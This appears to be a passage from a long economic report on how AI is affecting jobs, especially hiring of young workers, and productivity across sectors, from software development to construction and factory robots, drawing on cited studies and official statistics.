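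Survey respondents thought AI could do more of their work than the observed exposure of their occupations suggests, perhaps because heavy users were more likely to take part. Respondents in high- and low-exposure occupations expected AI's share of their work to grow by about the same amount over the next year. If they are right, AI will do more of the work in every occupation without closing the gap between them. But the expectations of construction managers who use Claude every week are weak evidence of how AI will affect bricklayers.

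### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure scores and compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

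Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110% of their 2022 employment instead of 89%. Since 89 ÷ 110 is about 0.81, they were 19% short. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. (Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they are not comparable.)

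Older workers had no such shortfall. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The shortfall among young workers came from reduced hiring rather than more job losses. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed group.

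Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but not in the second. The economists suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained on the job, and that textbook knowledge is most of what new graduates bring.

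Other changes since 2022 could have produced the same pattern. Interest rates rose, remote work made it easier to move office jobs elsewhere, and demand for graduates may have weakened. The economists tested these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations after adjusting for each one:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
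| None | −17.9 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Education explains about half of it, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. AI could still be the cause. If it is replacing the knowledge people acquire at university, its effects should appear in occupations with many graduates, and adjusting for education would hide some of those effects.

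The role of remote work is also disputed. According to Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the estimated effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply, often to nothing, once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work and found that their estimate changed much less, but they studied employment instead of hiring.

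There are two more reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' summary of their latest results, traces that difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. It describes the findings as early indicators and does not claim that AI caused the whole decline.

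### Small effects and null results

Other studies have found little or nothing. Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of American workers with that among the 30% who had no observed exposure. The difference had barely changed since late 2022, and their method would have detected a change of about one percentage point. They also mention research by the Budget Lab at Yale that found no remarkable shifts in the mix of occupations across the American economy up to late 2025.

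For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Using chatbots had no detectable effect on either, and the data were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a percent or two.

These results may be compatible with a fall in young people's employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change among them barely affects the total. A graduate who never gets a first job may not appear in the unemployment figures for any occupation. The Danish study mostly shows what happened to people who already had jobs, in the first two years of chatbots.

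Massenkoff and McCrory did find some evidence of the hiring problem in a government survey. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. People over 25 saw no such drop.

Comparisons between firms also suggest a slowdown in junior hiring. Gan cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who used online career records of about 65 million Americans. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their business had fallen about 9% relative to other firms, mainly because they hired less. But these firms may have been planning other changes too.

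Companies that use AI heavily describe a similar pattern. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have become a smaller share of the technical jobs the company hires for. By August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. An AI developer is an extreme case, but if AI does reduce demand for junior staff, the effect should appear early at such a company.

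### AI use and earlier digital technology

Occupations exposed to AI were growing slowly before generative AI existed. To address this, Gan divided work into execution, such as writing a report or entering data, and evaluation, such as checking whether the report is right. If AI makes first drafts easy to produce, it should reduce the need for people who mostly execute more than the need for people who mostly evaluate.

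White-collar occupations with more execution were already growing more slowly before ChatGPT. In 2022–25, those with ten percentage points more execution grew about 1.4 points a year less. The difference was the same in 2016–19 and smaller in 2012–16. Occupations with high 2023 exposure scores had also been growing more slowly before ChatGPT. That tendency was stronger after 2022 than during the pandemic, but not clearly stronger than in 2016–19.

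Gan then compared the same occupation in different industries, for instance accountants in banks with accountants in building firms. This controls for anything that affects all accountants equally. The industry data came from a Census Bureau survey that asked firms in 19 sectors whether they had used AI in 2017. The share of firms using AI ranged from 1.5% in agriculture to 7.1% in the information sector, and these shares correlate strongly (0.89) with the sectors' AI use in 2025–26.

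The results don't clearly show an effect of AI. Execution-heavy occupations grew more slowly in 2022–25 in the sectors that used more AI. But the estimate for 2016–19 was about as large, though less certain, and the pattern disappeared over 2019–25 as a whole.

Sectors that used more AI also used more cloud computing and specialised software, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.90 respectively across the 19 sectors. When Gan included all three in the same calculation, slower growth was associated with specialised software, while the estimate for AI changed sign and was too uncertain to mean much.

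This problem affects almost any comparison between industries. A correlation of 0.92 means differences in cloud use account for about 85% of the variation in AI use (0.92² ≈ 0.85). The rest comes from a few sectors that use slightly more or less AI than their cloud use predicts, and 19 sectors are too few to learn much from such small differences.

If productivity rises faster in finance than in construction over the next few years, AI may be only part of the reason. Banks use more AI than construction firms, but they also spent more on software and cloud computing in the 2010s. If the productivity J-curve is right, some returns on those investments could arrive late, in the same years and industries as the returns on AI. The two technologies may also depend on each other, because an AI system can work with a bank's customer records only if the bank has already digitised them. In that case,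 economists could not cleanly separate AI's share of the gain.

Comparing industries within the same sector should help, since they are more alike. Gan did this for 198 industries, using the share of each industry's staff who were AI specialists in 2016. He found no clear effect in 2022–25, but 158 of the industries had no recorded specialists, and within sectors the measure poorly predicted which industries later adopted AI. More convincing evidence would come from comparing similar firms that got AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their prospects, as happened with broadband in Norway, or from experiments that give AI to some workers but not others.

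## Where have AI's productivity gains appeared so far?

American output per hour has grown faster since 2022 than in the 2010s, and growth has been especially strong in information, finance and professional services, the sectors most exposed to AI. But the information sector's productivity was already growing quickly before generative AI, and retailers and wholesalers lead in the latest official figures for total factor productivity (TFP). AI is probably contributing, but industry statistics can't yet show how much.

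The national pickup in productivity growth is modest by historical standards. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm businesses has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle (2007–19) but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. Single quarters are a poor guide because the estimates can change substantially. BLS first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6%, then revised it to 4.9%, according to its *Productivity* page.

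### Faster growth from fewer industries

In a February 2026 bulletin, the Kansas City Fed reported that labour productivity grew about 1.2% a year in the 2010s and 2.5% a year from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. The bank ranked industries from the lowest contribution to productivity growth to the highest and plotted the running total, as in the first section. In the recent period, the total stayed at or below zero until industries making up about 64% of the economy had been added.

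Industries making up 36% of the economy supplied all of the net productivity growth. In the other 64%, gains in some industries only offset losses in others. Growth was spread more evenly across industries in the 2010s.

The four largest contributors to productivity growth were retailing, information, professional services and real estate. The same four had led in the 2010s, and their contributions had nearly doubled on average since then. Within the information sector, the gains moved from broadcasting and telecommunications towards data processing and publishing, which includes software. In professional services, they came mainly from computer systems design and various other business services. Growth was therefore strongest in businesses that make or run software, and weaker in information-heavy work generally.

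The bank also compared productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025 with the share of firms using AI in each industry. The line that best fits the data is:

yearly productivity growth (%) = 0.80 + 0.20 × share of firms using AI (%)

By this formula, growth would be 1.8% in an industry where 5% of firms use AI and 5.8% in one where 25% do. The link is statistically significant, but adoption accounts for only 19% of the variation in growth between industries (an R-squared of 0.19).

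The line is also too steep to be AI's effect alone, so fast-growing industries must differ from slow ones in other ways as well. It implies that going from no firms using AI to all of them would raise an industry's growth by 20 percentage points a year. If only the adopting firms gained, they would have to improve 20 points a year faster than they otherwise would, or perhaps half that if their share of the workforce is twice their share of firms. Gains that large are hard to believe for firms that mostly used AI for marketing copy and office paperwork.

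AI adoption explains even less about which industries drove the national pickup in productivity growth. The Kansas City Fed found that it accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions to growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though manufacturers used AI much less.

Comparing adoption with the change in each industry's growth rate would be more informative than either of these tests. The first doesn't account for whether the heavy adopters were already growing faster. The second does compare each industry with its own past, but a small change in a large industry's growth rate can change its contribution a lot.

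### The three most exposed sectors

*International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, a July 2026 Dallas Fed article by Davis, groups sectors by what AI could do in them rather than by how many firms use it. Information, finance and professional services ranked highest on an AI exposure index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Since the start of 2024, productivity has grown 3.7% a year in those three sectors and 1.7% in the rest of the economy. The three sectors account for 16% of hours worked but 40% of the productivity gains.

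The gains are less concentrated than a comparison of 40% with 16% suggests, because these sectors produce much more per hour than average and so make up a larger share of value added than of hours. They contributed 40% of the 2.4% annual growth in national productivity, or about 0.96 percentage points. Dividing that by the sectors' own growth of 3.7% implies a weight of about 26%, so they would have supplied about a quarter of the gains even if they had grown at the average rate.

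These sectors' faster growth added about half a percentage point a year to the national figure (0.26 × 2.0 = 0.52). This is a rough upper limit on what AI could have added through them, assuming they would otherwise have grown as fast as the rest of the economy.

### The information sector's head start

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2% across the whole economy.

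The same article puts average annual growth since 2010 at 7.7% for the information sector and 1.2% for the economy, so the sector's lead averaged about 6.5 percentage points over a period that mostly predates generative AI. In the latest year the lead was 11.5 points, so only about 5 points of it are new. That increase comes from one year of data on a sector with volatile growth. The sector employs 1.8% of American workers and produces a little over 5% of GDP, so growing six points faster than its own average adds only about 0.3 points to national growth.

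Productivity is uneven across the sector. The table compares some of the service industries in BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). Most of the long-run averages start in 1987.

| Industry | Output per hour, 2025 | Long-run yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | +12.9% | +9.7% |
| Wireless telecommunications | +8.8% | +10.7% |
| Wired telecommunications | −10.8% | +2.7% |
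| Newspaper publishers | +4.4% | −0.2% |
| Commercial banking | +3.2% | +2.6% |
| Engineering services | −0.2% | +1.1% |
| Long-distance railways | +11.3% | +3.3% |
| Power generation and supply | +3.5% | +2.3% |
| Couriers and messengers | −8.5% | −2.3% |

Software publishers had the largest gain of the 30 industries in the release. But their productivity had risen only 4.0% in 2024, so over the two years it grew about 8.4% a year, slightly less than the long-run average. Railways came second, at 11.3%, mostly because they moved a little more freight with 8% fewer hours of work. Newspapers' productivity rose even though their output fell 5.6%, because hours worked fell 9.6%.

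Productivity rose in half of those 30 industries and in 41 of 85 manufacturing and mining industries. Gains were much more common in trade. In a separate release, BLS reported that productivity rose in 35 of 46 trade industries, with output per hour up 4.4% in wholesaling and 2.9% in retailing. Wholesalers and retailers use AI less than average, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause of their gains.

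### Total factor productivity is lagging

Total factor productivity shows whether workers are producing more only because their employers have bought more equipment and services. This table shows changes in six sectors in 2024, using data from BLS's *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025).

| Sector | TFP | Output | Capital | Labour | Energy, materials and bought-in services |
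|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +0.8% | +4.1% | +6.5% | −0.9% | +2.8% |
| Finance and insurance | −0.8% | +2.0% | +2.6% | 0.0% | +7.0% |
| Professional and technical services | +1.2% | +3.6% | +4.6% | +0.8% | +5.1% |
| Retail trade | +6.0% | +6.2% | +3.6% | −0.8% | −1.2% |
| Wholesale trade | −1.2% | −1.0% | +2.1% | +1.1% | −1.4% |
| Construction | +1.2% | +3.6% | +3.6% | +2.1% | +2.4% |

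Information, finance and professional services produced more per unit of labour in 2024, but they also used much more capital and bought more from other businesses. In finance, purchases rose so much faster than output that total factor productivity (TFP) fell. TFP grew as fast in construction as in professional services, and much faster in retailing.

Total factor productivity rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service's summary of BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*. In 2024 it rose in 12 of 19, if manufacturing counts as one industry. Wholesale trade went from one of the worst results to the best within a year, so a single year's ranking is weak evidence of any technology's effect. Sales of AI hardware could also explain part of the gain, because official statistics class some companies that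 design goods and have them made abroad as wholesalers.

Information-heavy work did better in longer-run figures. Professional and technical services tied with mining for the second-fastest TFP growth between 2019 and 2024, according to BLS's *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026). Professional and technical services also produced most of the increase in national TFP growth compared with 2007–19, according to BLS's 2024 release. But those years include the pandemic, and few firms used generative AI for most of that period.

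Total factor productivity growth across private nonfarm businesses slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, while investment continued to rise. Indeed Hiring Lab cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) finding that software investment grew 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than investment in any other type of asset. BLS treats software investment as a proxy for AI adoption, but much of that money must have gone to ordinary software, since ChatGPT came out halfway through the period.

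The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes the economy alternates between long spells of high and low productivity growth. It estimates the probability that the last quarter of 2025 belonged to a high-growth spell at 57% using labour productivity, but only 21% using TFP.

The bank's economists see some reason for hope in the 1990s boom. Labour productivity pulled ahead of TFP from about mid-1996, and when they reran the model using data only up to 1997, it also gave mixed signals. Weak TFP growth therefore doesn't rule out a boom, and the J-curve is one reason it might precede one. But because the 1990s boom did happen, we would also need to know how often such signals have appeared without a boom following to judge how reliable they are.

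### The United States and Europe

Davis's comparison of the United States with Europe is the best attempt so far to separate AI from other causes of growth in the exposed sectors. AI can do the same tasks in a German bank as in an American one, so Davis gave each sector the same exposure score in every country. But some countries use AI much more than others. If exposed sectors were growing quickly for another reason, such as cheaper cloud computing, the link between exposure and growth should appear in Europe too.

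Davis found no such link across the EU as a whole. Davis repeated the calculation for the larger EU countries and compared the results with an Anthropic index of Claude use per working-age person, in which the world average is 1. The United States scored 3.69 at the end of 2025, Estonia 3.05, France 2.66, the EU 1.85, Germany 1.79 and Poland 1.41. The link between exposure and productivity growth was stronger in countries that used Claude more. In Germany and Spain, which use Claude relatively little, productivity in the exposed sectors grew slowly. The United States was on the same trend line as the European countries.

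This makes a coincidence less likely, but as Davis acknowledges, the comparison shows correlation and not causation. The index covers one company's product, which is especially popular with programmers, so a country with a strong software industry would score high even if AI had not raised productivity. American industries that used a lot of IT also outpaced their European counterparts in the 1990s, so an American lead in these sectors is not new. The next step would be to check whether the cross-country pattern existed before 2022.

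Davis cites another study that surveyed AI use in EU firms. It found that productivity grew faster where firms used AI more, after allowing for differences between countries and industries. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviews 44 studies of individual firms. They also usually find positive but limited effects, though the estimates vary widely. One reason for the variation is that using AI to cut costs, win customers or invent products should affect productivity differently, but only four of the studies recorded what firms used AI for.

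### Other reasons productivity might have risen

Some of the pickup came too early for AI to have caused it. In autumn 2023, fewer than 4% of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services. According to Davis, productivity growth in the less exposed part of the economy peaked that year and has been falling since. The Kansas City Fed's comparison starts in autumn 2022, after output per hour had dropped in the first half of the year, so the growth it measures includes some recovery.

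Tariffs distorted the 2025 figures. Companies rushed to import goods before the new duties took effect, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter, then grew 3.8% in the second and 4.3% in the third, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. Some of the rapid productivity growth later that year was therefore a rebound. Treasury & Risk's *US productivity accelerates to fastest pace in two years* (2026) suggests that tariffs may also have pushed companies to find savings.

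Immigration policy also makes productivity harder to measure. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* raises the possibility that official figures leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. The figures would then include the output but miss some of the hours, making productivity look too high. This error could matter in farming, construction and restaurants, but it is a poor explanation for rapid growth at software companies.

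For those companies, the main rival explanation is a delayed benefit from cloud computing and specialised software, discussed in the previous section. Successful industries can also afford to experiment, so productivity growth may lead to AI use as well as result from it.

### More code, but few more releases

Most experiments find that AI makes people 15–50% more productive at particular tasks such as writing, coding and answering customers, but the industry figures are ambiguous. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) may help explain the difference, as it follows the gains through software development, from a line of code to a finished product.

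The researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to see when each developer adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI now may be using it privately. They also applied the method to coding tools without AI, to check that it did not produce large effects for any new tool.

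The first tools, from 2022, suggested code as the developer typed. Later ones could edit whole files alongside the developer, and the latest can finish a task unsupervised. The first generation increased the number of commits, the batches of changes that developers save together, by 40%. The increase was 140% with the first two generations and 180% with all three. The next table shows the effect of using all three on each stage of the work.

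| Stage | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Developers who wrote 17 times as much code released only 30% more software. The economists say this is because people still have to review the changes, fit them together and decide what to release. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, which is low enough that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other.

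A simplified version of their model shows how strong this constraint is. Suppose a team's output depends equally on the amount of code and on its capacity to review it, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and no amount of code raises it further. But doubling both code and review capacity doubles output. Tools that help with review and testing could therefore matter more than tools that write code even faster.

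More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 on Apple's and Chrome's stores, with a milder rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in the three months after release did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The study cites a similar pattern in publishing, where Reimers and Waldfogel found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

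This matters for the industry statistics because they measure price-adjusted sales, not code or drafts. An app that nobody buys adds almost nothing to measured output. In Castellacci's example, KPMG combined a purchased AI assistant with its own archive of past software projects, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. That is almost a fifth of an eight-hour day, but KPMG's measured productivity rises only if the consultants spend the saved time on more paid work or the firm needs fewer hours for the same projects.

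The coding study covers public projects and app stores but not the software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. It measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Quartz (2026) also points out that code written today may reach users months later, and that tools that work unsupervised became widely available only in mid-2025. The gap between code and releases could therefore shrink.

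Workers can misjudge how AI affects their productivity. In an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR later found some signs of a speedup with newer tools, but considered the evidence unreliable.

### The growth from building AI

AI also raises output before anyone uses it, because companies are spending so much to build it. In the third quarter of 2026, American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4%. Investment in information processing equipment, which includes the computers in data centres, grew at an annual rate of 37.4% (about 8% within the quarter), and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Wiseman's (2026) Associated Press report, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Constructing the data centres is a separate and smaller expense, which the Census Bureau estimates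 was about $40 billion a year by mid-2025.

Investment adds to GDP only to the extent that it buys domestic production. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, $70 million of it on servers made abroad and $30 million on American builders and equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $70 million of imports, so GDP rises by only $30 million.

In 2025 the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software, about 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of that year. The calculation did not subtract imports, though much of the equipment came from countries such as Taiwan and Mexico. Furman also thought that without the investment boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow, perhaps making up about half of the difference.

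Factory output fits the view that imports are large. In the quarter when equipment investment grew at a 37.4% rate, American output of durable goods, which include computers and chips, grew at a 3.1% rate, and manufacturing output as a whole grew at a 0.6% rate, according to BLS. Manufacturing productivity was slightly lower than a year earlier. Computers are only part of durable goods, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the equipment was imported, but the boom has clearly not spread to factories in general.

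Some physical industries gain from the construction of data centres. Builders and electricians get more work, and chip makers get more orders, though factories in Taiwan make many of the chips that American companies design. The power industry may be benefiting already. Its output grew 4.9% in 2025, according to BLS, compared with a long-run average of 1.7% a year, and hours worked rose 1.4% after decades of decline. Data centres are one likely reason, along with the weather and other new uses of electricity.

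AI investment may be hurting housing. Wiseman reported that investment in homes fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its sixth fall in seven quarters, and blamed high mortgage rates. AI companies compete with homebuilders for electricians, and borrowing by AI companies may push up interest rates. But mortgage rates also depend on other factors, including inflation and government borrowing, so it is unknown how much AI has contributed to the decline.

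### Gains from using AI

An extra data centre raises a builder's sales even if the builder never uses AI, and the builder's productivity may not change. By contrast, if a law firm used AI to complete 10% more contracts with the same staff, equipment and purchases, and clients were just as satisfied, its TFP would rise by 10%.

The information sector is hard to classify because it both uses AI and sells it. A newspaper that edits articles with AI is a user, but a company that rents computers to AI developers is a supplier, and its output can grow quickly without many new employees. BEA and BLS put both in the same sector, so the sector's 13.7% growth in output per worker mixes gains from using AI with gains from selling it, along with the effect of new equipment.

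Finance and most professional services would provide a cleaner test, since few of their firms sell AI. The evidence would be convincing if TFP grew faster than its earlier trend in firms that adopted AI early, but not in similar firms that adopted it late. Finance showed no such acceleration in 2024, when its TFP fell. TFP in professional services grew 1.2% that year, but the sector includes computer systems designers, who often build AI for other companies. The largest TFP gains in 2024 and 2025 came from retailers and wholesalers, which sell little AI but also use relatively little of it.

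## Why might physical industries change more slowly?

Software can reach a million new users in a day, but someone has to build, deliver and install each robot. Physical work also varies more from place to place than office work, and mistakes can injure people. These obstacles slow some physical industries more than others. Factories had about five million industrial robots in 2025, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in 14 American cities by September 2026, while measured productivity in construction has been falling for half a century.

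### The decline of construction productivity

The average American construction worker produced about as much in 2023 as in 1948, according to a 2025 Richmond Fed brief, while output per worker in the whole economy more than tripled. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* that construction productivity grew faster than the economy's in the 1950s and well into the 1960s, then began to fall. By 2020, value added per construction worker was about 40% lower than in 1970.

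Construction is large enough for its productivity to affect national living standards. In the United States, construction's labour productivity fell by about 1% a year between 1970 and 2020. If it had risen by 1% a year instead, national productivity would have grown about 0.18 percentage points a year faster, and output per worker would now be about 10% higher. Construction productivity also fell in 16 of 29 rich countries between 1996 and 2019. Across all 29, it grew by an average of only 0.4% a year, compared with 1.6% for their economies as a whole.

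Measurement error could explain some of the decline in construction productivity, if statisticians mistook improvements in buildings for inflation. Until 1969, the official price index for construction rose at almost the same rate as prices in general, about 2.4% a year. Since then it has risen 5.5% a year, compared with 3.4% for prices in general. When Goolsbee and Syverson adjusted builders' output with the general index instead, the decline disappeared and construction nearly kept pace with the economy.

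That calculation shows how much depends on the construction index, but it doesn't show that the index is wrong. If buildings had become much better, builders would probably have paid for better materials and more skilled workers. But material prices rose about as fast as prices in general, and construction workers' pay rose only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than pay elsewhere.

Counting houses avoids relying on the price index. Each worker in the industry built an average of 2.63 single-family homes a year in the early 1990s, and 2.35 in the five years to 2020. Houses also became larger, so floor space per worker rose, but only by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the economy's rate of productivity growth. For blocks of flats, neither measure improved.

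Floor space doesn't capture better insulation or wiring, and houses may not represent roads and offices. Leo Sveikauskas and colleagues built more accurate price indexes for some kinds of construction and found smaller declines in productivity, or even modest growth. Measurement error could therefore have made slow growth look like a steep fall, but it is much less likely to have hidden gains like those in manufacturing, where output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

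### Software on building sites

Construction fell behind even though it kept investing. Its capital stock grew 7.8-fold between 1950 and 2020, slightly more than the economy's. The national accounts recorded no software or research assets in the industry until 1970. These assets then grew faster than in the rest of the economy, while construction's productivity fell. But in 2020 the industry still had only about a tenth as much of this capital per employee as other industries.

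Software has changed how people plan buildings, but planning software doesn't make it much quicker to hang a door or lay a brick. A digital model can show that a pipe will run through a beam before anyone orders the steel, and contractors use software to estimate costs and schedule crews.

Suppose office work takes up 15% of the hours on a construction project. If AI halves that time, total hours fall by 7.5% and output per hour rises by about 8%. Even if AI did all the office work, output per hour would rise by only 18%. AI could save more if better planning also saved time on site, where crews often wait for materials or for another trade to finish. That is the best reason to expect construction to gain from software alone, although several decades of scheduling software have not produced a visible gain.

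Good methods may also spread slowly between builders. Goolsbee and Syverson found that states with more productive construction industries did not gain a larger share of the country's construction between 1972 and 2017. If anything, their shares fell. A builder in Texas can't easily take work from one in Ohio, so inefficient firms face less pressure to change than Walmart's rivals did.

### Robots in factories and warehouses

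An AI system that can explain how to wire a socket still needs arms, sensors and a way to reach the wall before it can wire one. Each additional workplace needs its own machine or has to wait until one is available.

Factories have been buying industrial robots for decades. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the number in use grew 9% in 2025 and has more than doubled in seven years. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, including 354,000 in China, about 38,500 in the United States and fewer than 25,000 in Germany. The federation, a trade body, forecasts that annual installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year.

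Robots, like AI use, are concentrated in a few industries. In China, electronics, car, and metal and machinery makers installed 72% of the new robots in 2025, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports that carmakers installed 13,500 of about 38,000 new robots in the United States. On a car assembly line, each part arrives in the same position thousands of times, so a robot can repeat the same movement without much intelligence.

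Many factories could use far more of today's robots. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, about seven times the world average of 152, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). But other countries may not have reason to match it, because South Korea makes a lot of cars and electronics, which are easier to automate than clothes or food.

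Warehouses are also automating quickly. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots (robots for commercial work outside manufacturing) in 2025, 24% more than in 2024. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, a category that includes hospital delivery robots as well as warehouse machines. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of Amazon's robots carry shelves across flat floors that the company designed for them, and people still pick many of the individual items.

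### AI in American factories

AI could make factory equipment more useful, for example by spotting defects or predicting when a machine will break down. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when factories used it. They helped the Census Bureau write questions for a compulsory survey that sampled about a tenth of the country's 300,000 factories. The survey defined AI as a system that learns about its environment and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The questions covered uses such as maintenance and quality control, and technologies such as machine vision. Only about 23% of factories used any AI in 2021.

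AI use was initially associated with lower productivity. The economists compared factories of similar size and industry, with similar equipment, management and other software. Total factor productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation of extra AI use (a typical difference between one factory and the average). In a second dataset of roughly 55,000 manufacturing firms, they compared each firm in 2017 with itself in 2012 and found a loss of about 2%.

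They also reported a much larger loss of about 44% for a small group of factories that adopted AI only because they had the expertise. This estimate uses managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was an obstacle, and it assumes that those answers are linked to productivity only through AI use. That assumption is doubtful. A manager who has never considered using AI has no reason to mention a lack of expertise, so the answers may reflect more than skills. The smaller estimates are a better guide to the average factory.

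Part of the loss came from disruption that the economists could observe. Factories that used more AI had more unfinished goods waiting between stages of production, bought more robots and cut staff. In factories at least 25 years old, managers also dropped some useful routines, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline workers. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these routines explains about half of the productivity loss in older factories. The factories therefore really did become less efficient for a time, and the dip in this J-curve was not just a measurement error.

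Firms that were using AI by 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster in sales, employment and output per worker. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over those four years, while total manufacturing employment fell 1.5%. Young factories did best, with labour productivity growth about 2% higher. Early losses were smaller at firms trying to enter new markets and at factories that make a few products in a continuous flow.

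These gains are probably smaller for adopters as a whole, because the comparison leaves out firms that closed. The data also can't show how long a typical factory takes to recover what it lost. The study covers AI from before ChatGPT, which usually needed training on a factory's own data. Newer models can do more without such training, so they should be cheaper to set up, but a factory still has to rearrange its machines, stock and jobs around them.

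Among factory managers, 43% said cost had prevented or delayed AI use, and 28% cited trouble identifying uses. Only about 1% cited uncertainty about regulation or industry standards.

### Varied and dangerous workplaces

Job shops, which make small batches to order, are a particularly poor fit for industrial AI. Factories whose managers reported no lack of expertise generally used more AI, but this was not true of job shops. An inspection camera has to be trained on many examples of the same part, and a job shop may never make the same part twice.

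In construction, both the product and the workplace change from one project to the next. The ground, weather, design and crew all differ, and the floor a robot would stand on may not exist yet. A bricklaying robot called SAM could place bricks along a straight wall, but masons still had to tidy the mortar and build the corners.

Builders can get around the problem by making parts of buildings in a factory, where conditions are the same every day. Swedish builders construct many houses this way. But the factory needs steady orders to pay for itself, and construction demand rises and falls sharply. Katerra, an American company that raised about $2 billion to industrialise construction, went bankrupt in 2021.

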